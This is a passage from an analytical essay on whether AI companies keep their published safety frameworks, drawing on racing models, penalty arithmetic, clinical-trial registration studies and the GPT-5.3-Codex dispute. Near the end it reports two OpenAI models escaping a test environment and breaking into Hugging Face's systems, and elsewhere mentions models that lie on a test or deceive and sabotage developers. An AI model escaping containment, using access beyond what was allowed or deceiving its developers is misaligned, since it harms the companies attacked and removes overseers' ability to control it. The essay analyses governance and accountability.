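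Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its best judgement. Even an honest company could easily overestimate how close its rivals were, because overestimating would spare it a delay.

### Whether rivals would hold back anyway

The companies' reasoning assumes that rivals would not slow down too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when profit-seeking firms would hold back without government intervention. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a chance of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Both firms race if that chance is low. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the firms can settle into pacing, in which the leader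 waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. Either pattern can be stable when the chance is intermediate.

Pacing together is at least as profitable as racing together when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

Here λ is the risk of disaster from racing, expressed as a constant yearly rate, and g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. The difference α − β is the rate at which both firms' profits grow when both race. Suppose profits would grow by 20% a year and safety research moves at half the top speed. The right-hand side is then 0.5 × 20%, so the risk would have to be about 10% a year before joint restraint left the firms better off than racing. Even above that level, each firm might race because it expected the other to.

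This result weakens the sceptics' most pessimistic case, because a firm may keep a promise to slow down out of self-interest. In the middle range, where each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, a credible public plan could help both settle on restraint. But the firms in the model count only their own lost profits, so a risk that would alarm the public might still be too small to slow them. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until deployment, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. If they are right, a protocol that required developers to disclose their internal models would do more to sustain restraint than one that covered only releases.

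*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind led players in a short, stylised race to develop AI unsafely. If real developers behave the same way, a company is most likely to abandon its protocol when it is losing. This evidence is thin, because the main findings came from exploratory analyses that the researchers had not pre-registered, and because the experiment concentrated on risks to the players themselves, whereas a dangerous AI model can harm everyone.

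### When a breach pays

Whether a penalty would deter a breach depends partly on simple arithmetic. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release a model a month early, before it has finished the safeguards that its protocol promised. A company that cares only about money, and treats a 10% chance of losing $10 million as equal to a certain loss of $1 million, will gain from the breach when

B > p × (F + R).

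B is the benefit of releasing early, and p is the chance that someone catches the breach and penalises it. F is the fine, and R is everything else the company would lose, such as customers, staff or government contracts.

Take a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, or about $4.2 billion a month. Assume that a month's delay would cost it 1% of that month's revenue, which is about $42 million. A $1 million fine, the kind of sum now written into state AI laws, would cover about 2% of this even if the company were certain to pay it. The smaller the chance of a penalty, the larger the penalty has to be:

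| Assumed chance of a penalty (p) | Fine and other losses (F + R) needed to cancel a $42 million gain |
|---|---|
| 1 | $42 million |
| 0.5 | $83 million |
| 0.1 | $417 million |
| 0.01 | $4.2 billion |

The 1% and the values of p are illustrative assumptions. A delay could cost less, because some customers would wait and not all lost revenue is lost profit. It could also cost much more if a rival used the month to win customers who never came back. If the delay cost 10% of the month's revenue, every figure in the right-hand column would be ten times as large.

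Fines are the easiest term for lawmakers to change. At a p of 0.1, and with no other losses, the fine in this example would have to be about 0.8% of annual revenue. That percentage is the same for a company of any size, as long as a month's delay costs the same share of revenue. A fixed fine therefore becomes a weaker deterrent as a company grows, while a fine set as a percentage of revenue remains just as strong.

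Governments can raise p by requiring developers to publish test results, protecting employees who report breaches, or sending in outside reviewers. In the example, raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the necessary penalty from $417 million to $83 million. Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, which ask whether a framework and the way a company applies it are good enough to control the risks. Anthropic's policy provides for a third-party compliance review roughly once a year, but limits it to the main procedural commitments and excludes "substantive outcomes". Such a review could catch a missing report, but would be less likely to catch weak safeguards described in a report published on time.

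Sceptics and supporters of published protocols disagree most about the other losses, R. If news of a breach reduced the company's revenue by 1% for a year, the loss would be $500 million. At a p of 0.1, that would be enough to deter the early release without any fine. Reputation could therefore deter a breach in principle, even if few customers cared. But some customers want fewer safeguards and might welcome a breach.

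*Conditional Recall* (2025) summarizes research on commitment and notes that reputation works only when monitoring is accurate and players are patient. A company that expects the next year to decide who dominates the industry has little reason to be patient. Governments can make the penalty for breaking a protocol less dependent on public opinion, for example by barring companies that break theirs from public contracts.

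The benefit of early release, B, is the hardest term to change by checking one company at a time. A rule that delayed every developer would reduce B, because customers would have no newer model to switch to. Ordering a developer to withdraw a model released in breach would also remove some of the benefit.

Audits alone may not reduce what companies gain from racing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a White House accord under which AI companies accept safety controls and audits. It finds that audits can lower risk by increasing safety work, but each company still gains as much as before from speeding up. Requiring every company to devote 25% of its effort to safety would lower the risk under racing only from 75.0% to 53.6%, compared with 4.1% if the companies coordinated their pace. These percentages depend on the model's assumptions, but the gap suggests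 that checking each company's safeguards is a poor substitute for an agreement about speed.

The arithmetic also leaves out amendments. A company that rewrites its protocol before the release pays no fine, however large F and p may be. Heavier penalties for breaches could therefore lead developers to amend their protocols rather than breach them. To prevent this, a law could prohibit changes to the protocol for any model whose testing has begun, or require several months' notice before a weaker version takes effect. But under either rule, a developer that discovered a mistake in its plan would have to keep following the flawed plan for longer or ask a regulator for an exception.

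Governments can change their minds too, as Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example shows. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites a 2023 US order requiring developers of powerful models to share safety information with the government, which disappeared after a change of administration. If a company expects lawmakers to repeal a penalty, or regulators not to impose it on an important national business, its estimate of p will be low whatever the statute provides.

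## How often registered research plans are followed

Since 2005, dozens of research teams have compared the registry entries for several thousand medical trials with the papers that followed. Researchers who quietly change their planned outcomes usually risk little beyond embarrassment, so these comparisons are a fair test of whether the risk of exposure is enough to make people follow a public plan.

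### Sixty-seven trials in five journals

The most detailed comparison is *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019), from the Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine in Oxford. It checked every trial that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a guideline under which authors should report every outcome they specified in advance and disclose, with reasons, any change made after the trial began.

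For each trial, one researcher gathered the paper, its appendices, the registry entry and any protocol. The team took the planned outcomes from a protocol dated before the trial started or, if there was none, from the last version of the registry entry before that date. The researcher read the paper in full and marked each planned outcome as correctly reported, missing, or reported at the wrong rank, such as a primary outcome presented as a secondary one. The researcher separately listed outcomes that appeared only in the paper, unless the authors had said they were new. A second researcher checked the work, and a senior academic then repeated it in a meeting. Each trial took between one and seven hours.

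The team counted any openly declared change as correct reporting, whatever the reason, so the errors it recorded were undeclared changes. It also followed CONSORT in treating each time point as a separate outcome, because researchers who measured patients in weeks 2, 4 and 8 could otherwise report whichever week looked best.

Retraction Watch's *Top journals give mixed response to learning published trials didn’t proceed*, an interview with Ben Goldacre, includes examples of trial papers that departed from their plans. In a trial of a hepatitis C treatment, the number of patients who stopped taking the drugs because of side effects was a primary outcome in the registry but a secondary one in the paper. In a kidney cancer trial, the authors reported four of ten planned outcomes and declared only two of the six omissions. The missing outcomes included patients' anxiety and depression at six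 months.

Across all 67 trials, the researchers had planned 97 primary outcomes and correctly reported 74 (76%). They correctly reported 55% of their 818 secondary outcomes. They also added 365 outcomes without saying they were new, an average of more than five per trial.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Secondary outcomes correctly reported | Correction letters sent | Letters published |
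|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 31% | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 72% | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 70% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 65% | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 47% | 20 | 0 |
| All five | 67 | 76% | 55% | 58 | 23 |

The team wrote a correction letter for 58 of the trials, or 87%. Omitting a single secondary outcome was enough to earn a letter, and the average trial had twelve, so that figure makes the problem look worse than it was. In 13 trials, a primary outcome appeared nowhere in the paper, which is more worrying. The journals' scores are less informative, because the *BMJ* and *Annals* published so few trials in those six weeks.

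### What editors and researchers replied

The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. Goldacre and colleagues published their emails with the *New England Journal*, in which a deputy editor wrote that the journal had never required authors to comply with CONSORT. He said there wasn't space to report every secondary outcome, and that "any interested reader" could compare the paper with the registration and the protocol. Goldacre's team replied that this comparison could take hours, and that authors had found room for unplanned outcomes despite the supposed lack of space.

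*JAMA*'s editors wrote that inaccurate registry entries were mainly the responsibility of the people who run the registries. *Annals*' editors wrote that prespecification "is not an altar at which to worship". They complained that initial registry data often included outdated, vague or wrong entries, and said they relied mainly on protocols.

The complaint that registry entries are vague is fair. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (Jones, Keil and colleagues, 2015), a systematic review, found that in the typical survey about 15% of entries left the primary outcome undefined or unclear, and in one survey 48% did. Nobody can tell whether the researchers in those trials kept to their plans. The complaint that entries are outdated is weaker, because someone checking for changes needs the old version.

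The Oxford team found no public pre-trial protocol for any of the five *Annals* trials, and relying on protocols is reasonable only if readers can see them. One paper included a statement that its protocol was available on request, but when the team asked for it, the drug company Gilead replied that it was confidential. *Annals* then corrected the statement. In April 2016 the journal began requiring authors to submit protocols for publication, a change it said it had already planned.

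Some editors also disputed the coding. The *New England Journal of Medicine* gave journalists a list of six supposed errors in the assessment of one trial, and Goldacre and colleagues concluded that the journal was wrong about all six. In one case, its editors had confused the fourth week of treatment with a measurement due four weeks after treatment ended. The Oxford team was judging its own work, but it had posted its coding sheets online for anyone to check. It acknowledged two mistakes among 756 recorded discrepancies.

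*The Lancet* published most of its letters, after an average wait of 150 days, and left the trials' authors to reply. In a companion paper, Goldacre and colleagues reported that 20 teams replied to the 23 published letters, and that eight of them clearly acknowledged a specific discrepancy. One team explained that it had accidentally dropped assisted vaginal delivery from its analysis plan. Another blamed the word limit for its incomplete account of two primary outcomes, although it had added 16 outcomes that were not in its plan. Three teams said they should have updated the registry to match what they later reported, which would have made the current entry agree with the paper and left the change visible only in the registry's archive. One of the 58 trials received a formal correction to its outcomes, in the *BMJ*.

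The researchers behind PATHWAY-2, a trial of drugs for resistant high blood pressure, had a better defence. Like the remdesivir team, they said they had chosen their outcomes before learning which patients had received which drug. But the remdesivir paper told readers about the change. For PATHWAY-2, the Oxford team found conflicting lists of outcomes in the registries and the protocol. It objected that CONSORT requires researchers to declare any change made after a trial begins, even if they have not yet seen the results.

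COMPare is therefore strong evidence about how openly authors report changing their outcomes, but weaker evidence about bias, because the team did not judge why authors made the changes or whether the changes made a treatment look better.

### How common the changes are

Surveys covering more journals and longer periods have found similar problems. In *Comparison of registered and published primary outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues (2009) examined 323 trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology that appeared in leading journals in 2008, three years after the medical editors' registration rule took effect. They found no registration for 89 trials, and researchers had registered another 48 only after the trial ended. Other registrations did not clearly describe the primary outcome. That left 147 trials, fewer than half, with a usable registration.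 In 46 of those (31%), the published primary outcomes differed from the registered ones.

Jones and colleagues reviewed 27 such surveys, including this one. In the median survey, the same percentage of trials, 31%, had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. Results ranged from none of 66 trials to 23 of 25, excluding a survey with only one trial to compare.

*Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) pooled a larger set of 70 articles on primary outcomes, covering 6,314 studies. It estimated that 29% to 37% of studies had at least one primary-outcome discrepancy and 50% to 75% had at least one secondary-outcome discrepancy. A new survey of a particular field could plausibly find anything from 10% to 68% for primary outcomes. The reviewers tested whether publication year, discipline or the source of the trials explained this spread, but none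 clearly did.

More recent work shows little sign of improvement. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, a survey of gastroenterology and liver journals, found a major discrepancy in 27% of trials, after excluding 27 trials whose registered outcomes were too imprecise to compare. *Dissemination and outcome reporting bias in clinical malaria intervention trials* examined 466 journal papers and found that the primary outcomes completely disagreed with the registry in 27% and partly disagreed in another 21%. Only four papers gave specific reasons. In *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, Prieto, Ucci and colleagues (2026) still put the overall figure at about a third, although their review was not systematic and drew on many of the same older studies.

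### Changes inside the registry

The share of trials that depart from their registered plans is probably higher than a third. Researchers can edit a registry entry during a trial or long after it, and many surveys compare the paper only with the entry as it stands on the day of the check. These surveys miss a departure if someone has already edited the entry to match the paper.

Jones and colleagues found signs of this. The median discrepancy rate was 26% in surveys that used the current registry entry and 41% in surveys that used the outcome registered before the trial began.

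*Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* (Holst, Haslberger and colleagues, 2023) examined every version of the registry entries for 1,746 trials completed at German university medical centres between 2009 and 2017, and compared a random sample of 292 with their published papers. In 55% of the sample, researchers had changed a primary outcome after the trial started. Many of these changes were minor, such as moving a measurement from 24 hours to 48 hours, but in 23% of the sample researchers had added or dropped a primary outcome, or swapped one with a secondary outcome. In 14%, the latest registry entry matched the paper, so the change was visible only in earlier versions of the entry. Two of the 161 affected papers disclosed a change.

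Whether a trial appears to have followed its plan can depend on which version of its registry entry is compared with the paper. *Completeness and changes in data reporting pharmacological interventions to treat COVID-19* followed 122 drug trials. It found that 71% changed a primary outcome between the first and last registry versions, but only 7% did so between the last version and the paper. Someone who checked the paper against only the last version would have concluded that nearly all the teams had kept to their plans.

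Forbes, Lackey and colleagues (2026) also used version histories in *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials*. Their 54 trials all dated from after the 2017 US rule that required more precise entries, and 48% had a major change affecting a primary outcome. In most of the trials with substantive changes, these were recorded after the last measurement of the primary outcome, and in about 90% there was no acknowledgement of the change in either the registry or the paper. The study is small, and some of the late edits were probably harmless. The most common kind of change was a clearer or more specific description, which the 2017 rule was meant to encourage.

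Researchers sometimes explain why they changed their registered plans. *Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications* found changed primary outcomes in 19 of 87 registry entries for trials from early in the pandemic, and the researchers had justified eight of them in print. That is far better than the German record. The unusual public attention to the COVID-19 trials may have helped, though the study did not test this.

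Most comparisons have not found more discrepancies in industry-funded trials than in others. Of the nine surveys in Jones and colleagues' review that compared the two, eight found no significant difference and one found fewer discrepancies in the industry trials. The 2023 meta-analysis and the sleep study also suggested fewer changes with industry funding, while Holst and colleagues found more. Academic researchers with no product to sell also switch outcomes, which suggests that carelessness and the wish for a publishable result matter as well as money.

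### Whether the changes flatter the results

Prieto and colleagues describe an example of how much the choice of outcome can matter. Researchers applied eight definitions of bleeding to the data from one trial. Under one definition the treatment cut the odds of bleeding by about three-quarters, and under another it made almost no difference. The p-values ranged from below 0.001 to 0.89. Nothing suggested that the original trial team had abused this freedom, but a less scrupulous team could have picked its definition after seeing the results and reported either success or failure.

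Mathieu and colleagues could judge the effect of the discrepancy in 23 of their 46 trials, and in 19 of those (83%, though the sample is small) the change favoured a statistically significant result. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* pooled a larger set and found that between 49% and 66% of the outcome discrepancies that reviewers could classify favoured significance. However, it found no sign that trials with discrepancies were more likely than others to contain significant results. Prieto and colleagues cite a study of 389 trials, in which trials with altered primary outcomes reported larger treatment effects.

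Together, these results suggest that a sizeable minority of trials have a changed outcome that makes the treatment look better. They do not show that every switch is an attempt to mislead, but to a reader, a silent change made for a good reason looks the same as one for a bad reason.

### Heart trials before and after 2000

Surveys of discrepancies count researchers who departed from their plans, but not those who would have switched outcomes if their plans had not been public. Detecting this deterrent effect would require comparing trial results from before and after registration was introduced.

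Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs or dietary supplements against cardiovascular disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publishing, but none of the earlier ones.

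Registration might have produced the fall in the success rate by making researchers commit to a primary outcome. In 12 of the 25 later papers, the authors reported a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. Without a declared primary outcome, they could have presented that measure as the main finding. Kaplan and Irvin suggest that the success rate might then have looked much as it did before 2000.

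But none of the earlier trials were registered and all of the later ones were, so anything else that changed between the two periods could explain the fall.

Kaplan and Irvin examined several other possible explanations for the fall in positive results. About 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods, so a shift towards tougher comparisons with other effective drugs does not seem to explain it. Journals' preference for positive findings would have raised the share of positive results. Other explanations remain possible. Ordinary heart care had improved, so a new treatment had less left to add. The institute was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Revised reporting guidelines also arrived at almost the same time as the registry. Kaplan and Irvin say that their design does not allow them to conclude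 that registration caused the fall.

In their list of trials, the success rate fell just as steeply among those whose primary outcome was death, heart attack, stroke or a similar event, from about half to one in 21. A change in what trials measured therefore does not seem to explain the fall. Early trials often judged a treatment by its effect on blood pressure, weight or the state of an artery, which is easier to change than the number of heart attacks or deaths. Ten of the 17 early successes relied on such measures, and only four of the later trials used them.

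The same list also gives reason to doubt that registration was the cause. Eighteen of the 25 later trials first received funding in the 1990s, before ClinicalTrials.gov opened. Many of those teams must have registered after their trials were under way, though before they published. Registration could still have stopped them from switching outcomes at the end, but not all of them had publicly committed to a plan at the start.

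A more convincing test would compare registered and unregistered trials from the same years, or study a registration rule that applied to some funders earlier than others. Even then, researchers who registered voluntarily might be more careful than those who didn't. The heart trials are the most suggestive evidence that registration changed what researchers reported, but they are consistent with a large effect, a small one, or none.

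### Psychology and economics

Other disciplines took up pre-registration later and with fewer rules, and the 2023 meta-analysis found almost nothing to review outside medicine. Clinical psychology, which runs trials much like medical ones, had a poor early record. *Transparency of Outcome Reporting and Trial Registration of Randomized Controlled Trials* examined 70 trials in a leading clinical psychology journal. Researchers had registered 39 of them, but only two adequately, and the paper on one of those two departed from the registered outcomes.

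Laboratory psychologists usually register a different kind of plan, which covers their hypotheses, sample size, rules for excluding participants and statistical analysis. Claesen and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked 27 studies that had earned a badge for pre-registration from the journal *Psychological Science*. Only two had followed their plans completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed all its deviations and nine disclosed none. The researchers were early adopters who had volunteered for scrutiny, so bad faith probably doesn't explain most of the deviations. A longer plan also contains more commitments that researchers could break, and some will turn out to be impractical.

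In *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology*, van den Akker and colleagues (2023) examined hypotheses in a larger sample of 459 pre-registrations. About half of the studies they could assess left out at least one registered hypothesis, and more than half added one. They expected the added hypotheses to have significant results more often than the others, but did not find good evidence of this.

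The findings of a companion project, *Preregistration in practice* (2023), contrast with those from the heart trials. Van den Akker and colleagues matched 193 pre-registered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that had no pre-registration. Positive results were about as common in both groups. The pre-registered studies tended to have larger samples, and their authors more often calculated in advance how many participants they needed. Writing a plan may have led researchers to design better studies without making them report fewer positive results, but researchers who pre-register may also be more careful to begin with.

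The best evidence on how much a plan's content matters comes from economics. Many economists register a trial with a short entry, and some add a pre-analysis plan, which sets out the main outcomes and statistical tests in detail. *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur and colleagues, 2024) collected 15,992 test results from randomised trials published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. P-hacking means trying different analyses until one crosses the usual threshold for statistical significance. If many researchers do it, an unnaturally large number of published results will only just reach significance.

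Registration alone made no meaningful difference to p-hacking, but trials with a complete pre-analysis plan showed significantly less of it. Economists choose whether to write such a plan, so part of this difference may come from the kind of researcher who writes one. The result still makes sense, because a short registry entry that names "household welfare" as the outcome lets a researcher choose among dozens of measures without contradicting the entry.

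### What registration made visible, and what it prevented

Without dated registry entries, nobody could have counted most of these changes. Counting them also requires registries to keep old versions and people to read them. The Oxford team dropped its plans to continue beyond six weeks because the workload was heavy and journals rejected most of its letters. Journal editors could have asked authors about each discrepancy before publication with far less effort. But in one experiment, giving peer reviewers the registry details did not reduce discrepancies.

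It is much harder to say what registration prevented, because there is no good count of how often the same researchers would have switched outcomes without a public entry. The closest evidence is a 2011 Cochrane review, cited by Jones and colleagues, of studies that compared published papers with trial protocols, which researchers often do not make public. Those studies found discrepancies in 33% to 67% of trials. This range overlaps with the figures for public registries, so it is not clear that researchers follow a public entry more closely than a protocol. But protocols contain more detail than registry entries, so reviewers can find more discrepancies when they check papers against them.

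Registered trials do tend to be better reported in other ways. *Registration and reporting characteristics of trials investigating exercise therapy*, a review of exercise after knee replacement, found that 92% of teams that registered in advance explained how they chose their sample size, compared with 48% of those that never registered. The registered trials were also larger and more often ran at several hospitals, so their teams may have had more expertise and money. Still, only four of the 13 registered trials reported a single primary outcome that matched an unaltered registry entry.

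On this evidence, a public plan by itself makes many departures visible and prevents an unknown, probably modest, number of them. Plans seem to restrain researchers more when they are detailed enough to rule out convenient alternatives. The researchers COMPare caught faced few consequences, since most of their journals declined to correct the papers and two refused to print any of COMPare's letters.

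## Whether AI protocols are specific enough to be broken

In medicine, if a registry entry doesn't clearly name an outcome, nobody can tell whether the researchers kept to it. Detail seems to matter in economics too, where Brodeur and colleagues found less p-hacking only in studies with complete plans. AI protocols can be as hard to check as the unclear registry entries in medicine.

An AI developer can break a promise only if the promise rules something out, and outsiders can detect the breach only if they can tell what it rules out. Suppose a developer promises "appropriate safeguards" for any model that poses "serious risks". To show a breach, a critic would have to prove that the risks were serious and the safeguards inappropriate. But the developer decides what "serious" and "appropriate" mean, so it can release a model with weak safeguards and say they were appropriate.

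A numerical limit makes it easier to tell whether a developer has broken a protocol. Gallagher gives an example from xAI in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written on behalf of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. In August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding, but it could not dispute that the score was over the limit.

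### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

In December 2025 SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk management, published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which assesses how much twelve companies commit to in their written frameworks. It scores each company on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk-management practices in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and gives quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores.

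Under their standard, a company should set measurable limits in pairs. One limit might be a model's score on a test of dangerous knowledge, and the other how often the safeguards stop an attacker. If the model reaches its limit, the company must pause unless the safeguards reach theirs. A company should also state how much risk it will accept, as a probability and severity of harm, so that outsiders can see if it later accepts more.

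Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. The assessors calculated that a company that copied the best practice they had found on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

| Area | Median score | Score with every best practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards and other risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
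| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

Companies could gain most by copying one another's governance, such as who makes decisions and who audits them. Copying would help less with thresholds, which are part of risk analysis, where even the companies' combined best practices score only 39%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". The assessors suggest that good methods for analysing AI risk may still be under development, which partly excuses the companies.

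Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for the biggest decisions, including whether to pause development, and left it unclear who had the final say. They also tended to promise to develop safeguards later instead of naming them. The assessors concluded that outsiders would struggle to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its commitments.

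These scores measure vagueness only roughly, because a company loses points for omitting a subject as well as for treating it loosely, and the scoring involves judgement. Nuclear power and aviation also had decades to develop their practices. Because SaferAI scored documents, a careful company that wrote little down would score badly. But the document is the only standard outsiders can use to show that a company has committed a breach.

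### Evidence for the White House promises

When a promise comes without a test, anyone who wants to check it has to invent one. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* did this for the eight promises that AI companies first made in 2023. It divided them into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company limited access to its model weights to the staff who needed it. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 were enough to show that it had done what the question asked. The paper scored 16 companies this way and did not count leaks, news reports or outside analyses.

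The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Evidence was weakest for the promise to keep model weights secure, on which companies averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. On six of the eight promises, at least one company had a perfect score, so full public evidence was possible for most of them.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Companies have good reasons not to describe how they guard their model weights, and the researchers thought the promise to guard them was a poor fit for signatories that mostly do not develop models. Some questions were also hard to answer objectively. For example, companies had committed "generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and the researchers had to decide what counted as empowering them.

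The July 2023 version of the promises also covered only models more powerful overall than the current industry frontier, so a company slightly behind the leaders could release a new model to which the promises did not apply. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best.

The researchers recommended that future promises state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also suggested that companies report after six months on what they had done, partly to clarify whether the promise had changed what they did.

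### Who has the final say at OpenAI

A company can use firm language and still leave itself free to choose its own precautions. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI writes that models with High capability "must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize" the associated risk before deployment. But Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argue in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* that the framework guarantees no particular precaution.

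One study analyzed a policy framework using affordance theory, which examines what an object makes it possible for people to do. It sorted the framework's provisions by strength, from those that merely allow an action to those that demand it and leave no way around it. It found requests for tests in three areas (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself) but no demands.

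Their best evidence is the power OpenAI's framework gives the chief executive. The chief executive or a designee appoints the Safety Advisory Group, controls the resources for carrying out the framework, and can make decisions without the group taking part. The board may reverse a decision, but the framework does not specify when it must. If the chief executive released a dangerous model against the group's advice, OpenAI could still claim that it had followed the procedure.

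Other parts of the analysis are weaker. Coggins and colleagues base their conclusion partly on the claim that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", but a signed contract can be a PDF file too. They also argue that by dropping the "Medium" capability category from the framework, OpenAI encourages the release of models at that level, which seems a stretch. Their point about the chief executive's powers doesn't depend on either argument.

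*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary written soon after the new version came out, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI generally does not specify how confident it must be that its safeguards work.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The accompanying safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), says OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold but could not rule it out.

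The Midas Project accused OpenAI of omitting a required safeguard (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The group said a High cybersecurity rating required OpenAI to protect against misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, perhaps by deceiving them or sabotaging their work.

The dispute was about one row of a table in OpenAI's 2025 framework, which lists the High cybersecurity threshold, the associated risks and the safeguards in separate columns. One entry in the safeguards column reads "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" and applies to "large-scale internal deployment". That entry does not mention autonomy, but a passage in the risk column about models that could bypass OpenAI's own controls begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". A model has this capability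 if it can carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough for something like a serious cyberattack.

In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous. It had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy, and it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy.

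The Midas Project's reading fits the text better. OpenAI put other conditions in the safeguards column, such as "for external deployment", and could have put autonomy there too. OpenAI's reading is also hard to reconcile with an appendix to the framework, which lists several ways to show that a model meets the standard on misalignment, including showing that it cannot act autonomously. There would be little reason to include that option if these safeguards applied only to autonomous models, because High cybersecurity capability is the only rating in the table that explicitly triggers them.

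OpenAI's reading makes more sense given that the safeguards are supposed to reduce the risk described in the neighbouring column, which involves autonomy. But the company still needed reason to believe that the model was not autonomous. It admitted that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitute tests. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts had confirmed the results.

The system card contains evidence for both sides. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex, and OpenAI thought the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making discoveries after tens of hours on difficult cybersecurity tasks. But it solved none of the challenges in the security company Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks, and OpenAI's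 simulated networks were easier targets than well-defended real ones.

OpenAI assumed the model had High cybersecurity capability because it could not rule that out, but assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it had no robust way to rule that out. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, the protocol would have required the safeguards under either reading.

OpenAI probably did not meet the framework's requirements as the Midas Project reads them. It monitored its staff's use of Codex, but not in real time, and it acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal report on the safeguards for internal deployment. However, the framework does not define "large-scale", so OpenAI could have argued that its internal use was too small to count. It publicly relied on the autonomy argument instead.

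OpenAI also published its interpretation alongside the model that benefited from it. The Midas Project argued that the company should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". OpenAI did at least disclose its interpretation, while most of the researchers who switched trial outcomes didn't disclose the switch.

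California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation, and there appears to have been no public ruling that might have settled what the words meant. A similar argument began in July 2026 over another row of the table, after two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In a later Fortune article, Nolan (2026) reported that several experts thought the models had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether it agreed.

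Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought that on a plain reading the models had reached OpenAI's threshold. But he noted that the threshold refers to exploits "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the ones used against Hugging Face would qualify. A model can also reach the threshold, regardless of severity, by carrying out "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets", but OpenAI does not define "novel" or "hardened". Johnston also asked where the misalignment safeguards were now, since these models had reportedly operated on their own for days.

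In February, OpenAI said it would make its meaning more explicit in future versions of the framework. It had a chance to do so in the rewrite that Constantin reported in August. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for safeguards during training as still in progress.

OpenAI's separate framework for California's law is harder to breach on this point. In the section on safety mitigations, OpenAI promises "appropriate" measures and sets no specific rule for misalignment. It also describes most of its risk levels for loss of control over a model as "exploratory".

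### One commitment rewritten

OpenAI could have avoided much of the February dispute by stating the commitment in terms outsiders could check. The right-hand column below shows one hypothetical wording, with illustrative numbers.

| Part | 2025 framework | Checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | High cybersecurity capability, possibly combined with long-range autonomy | How many of 15 named network attacks the model completes without help, given 16 attempts at each |
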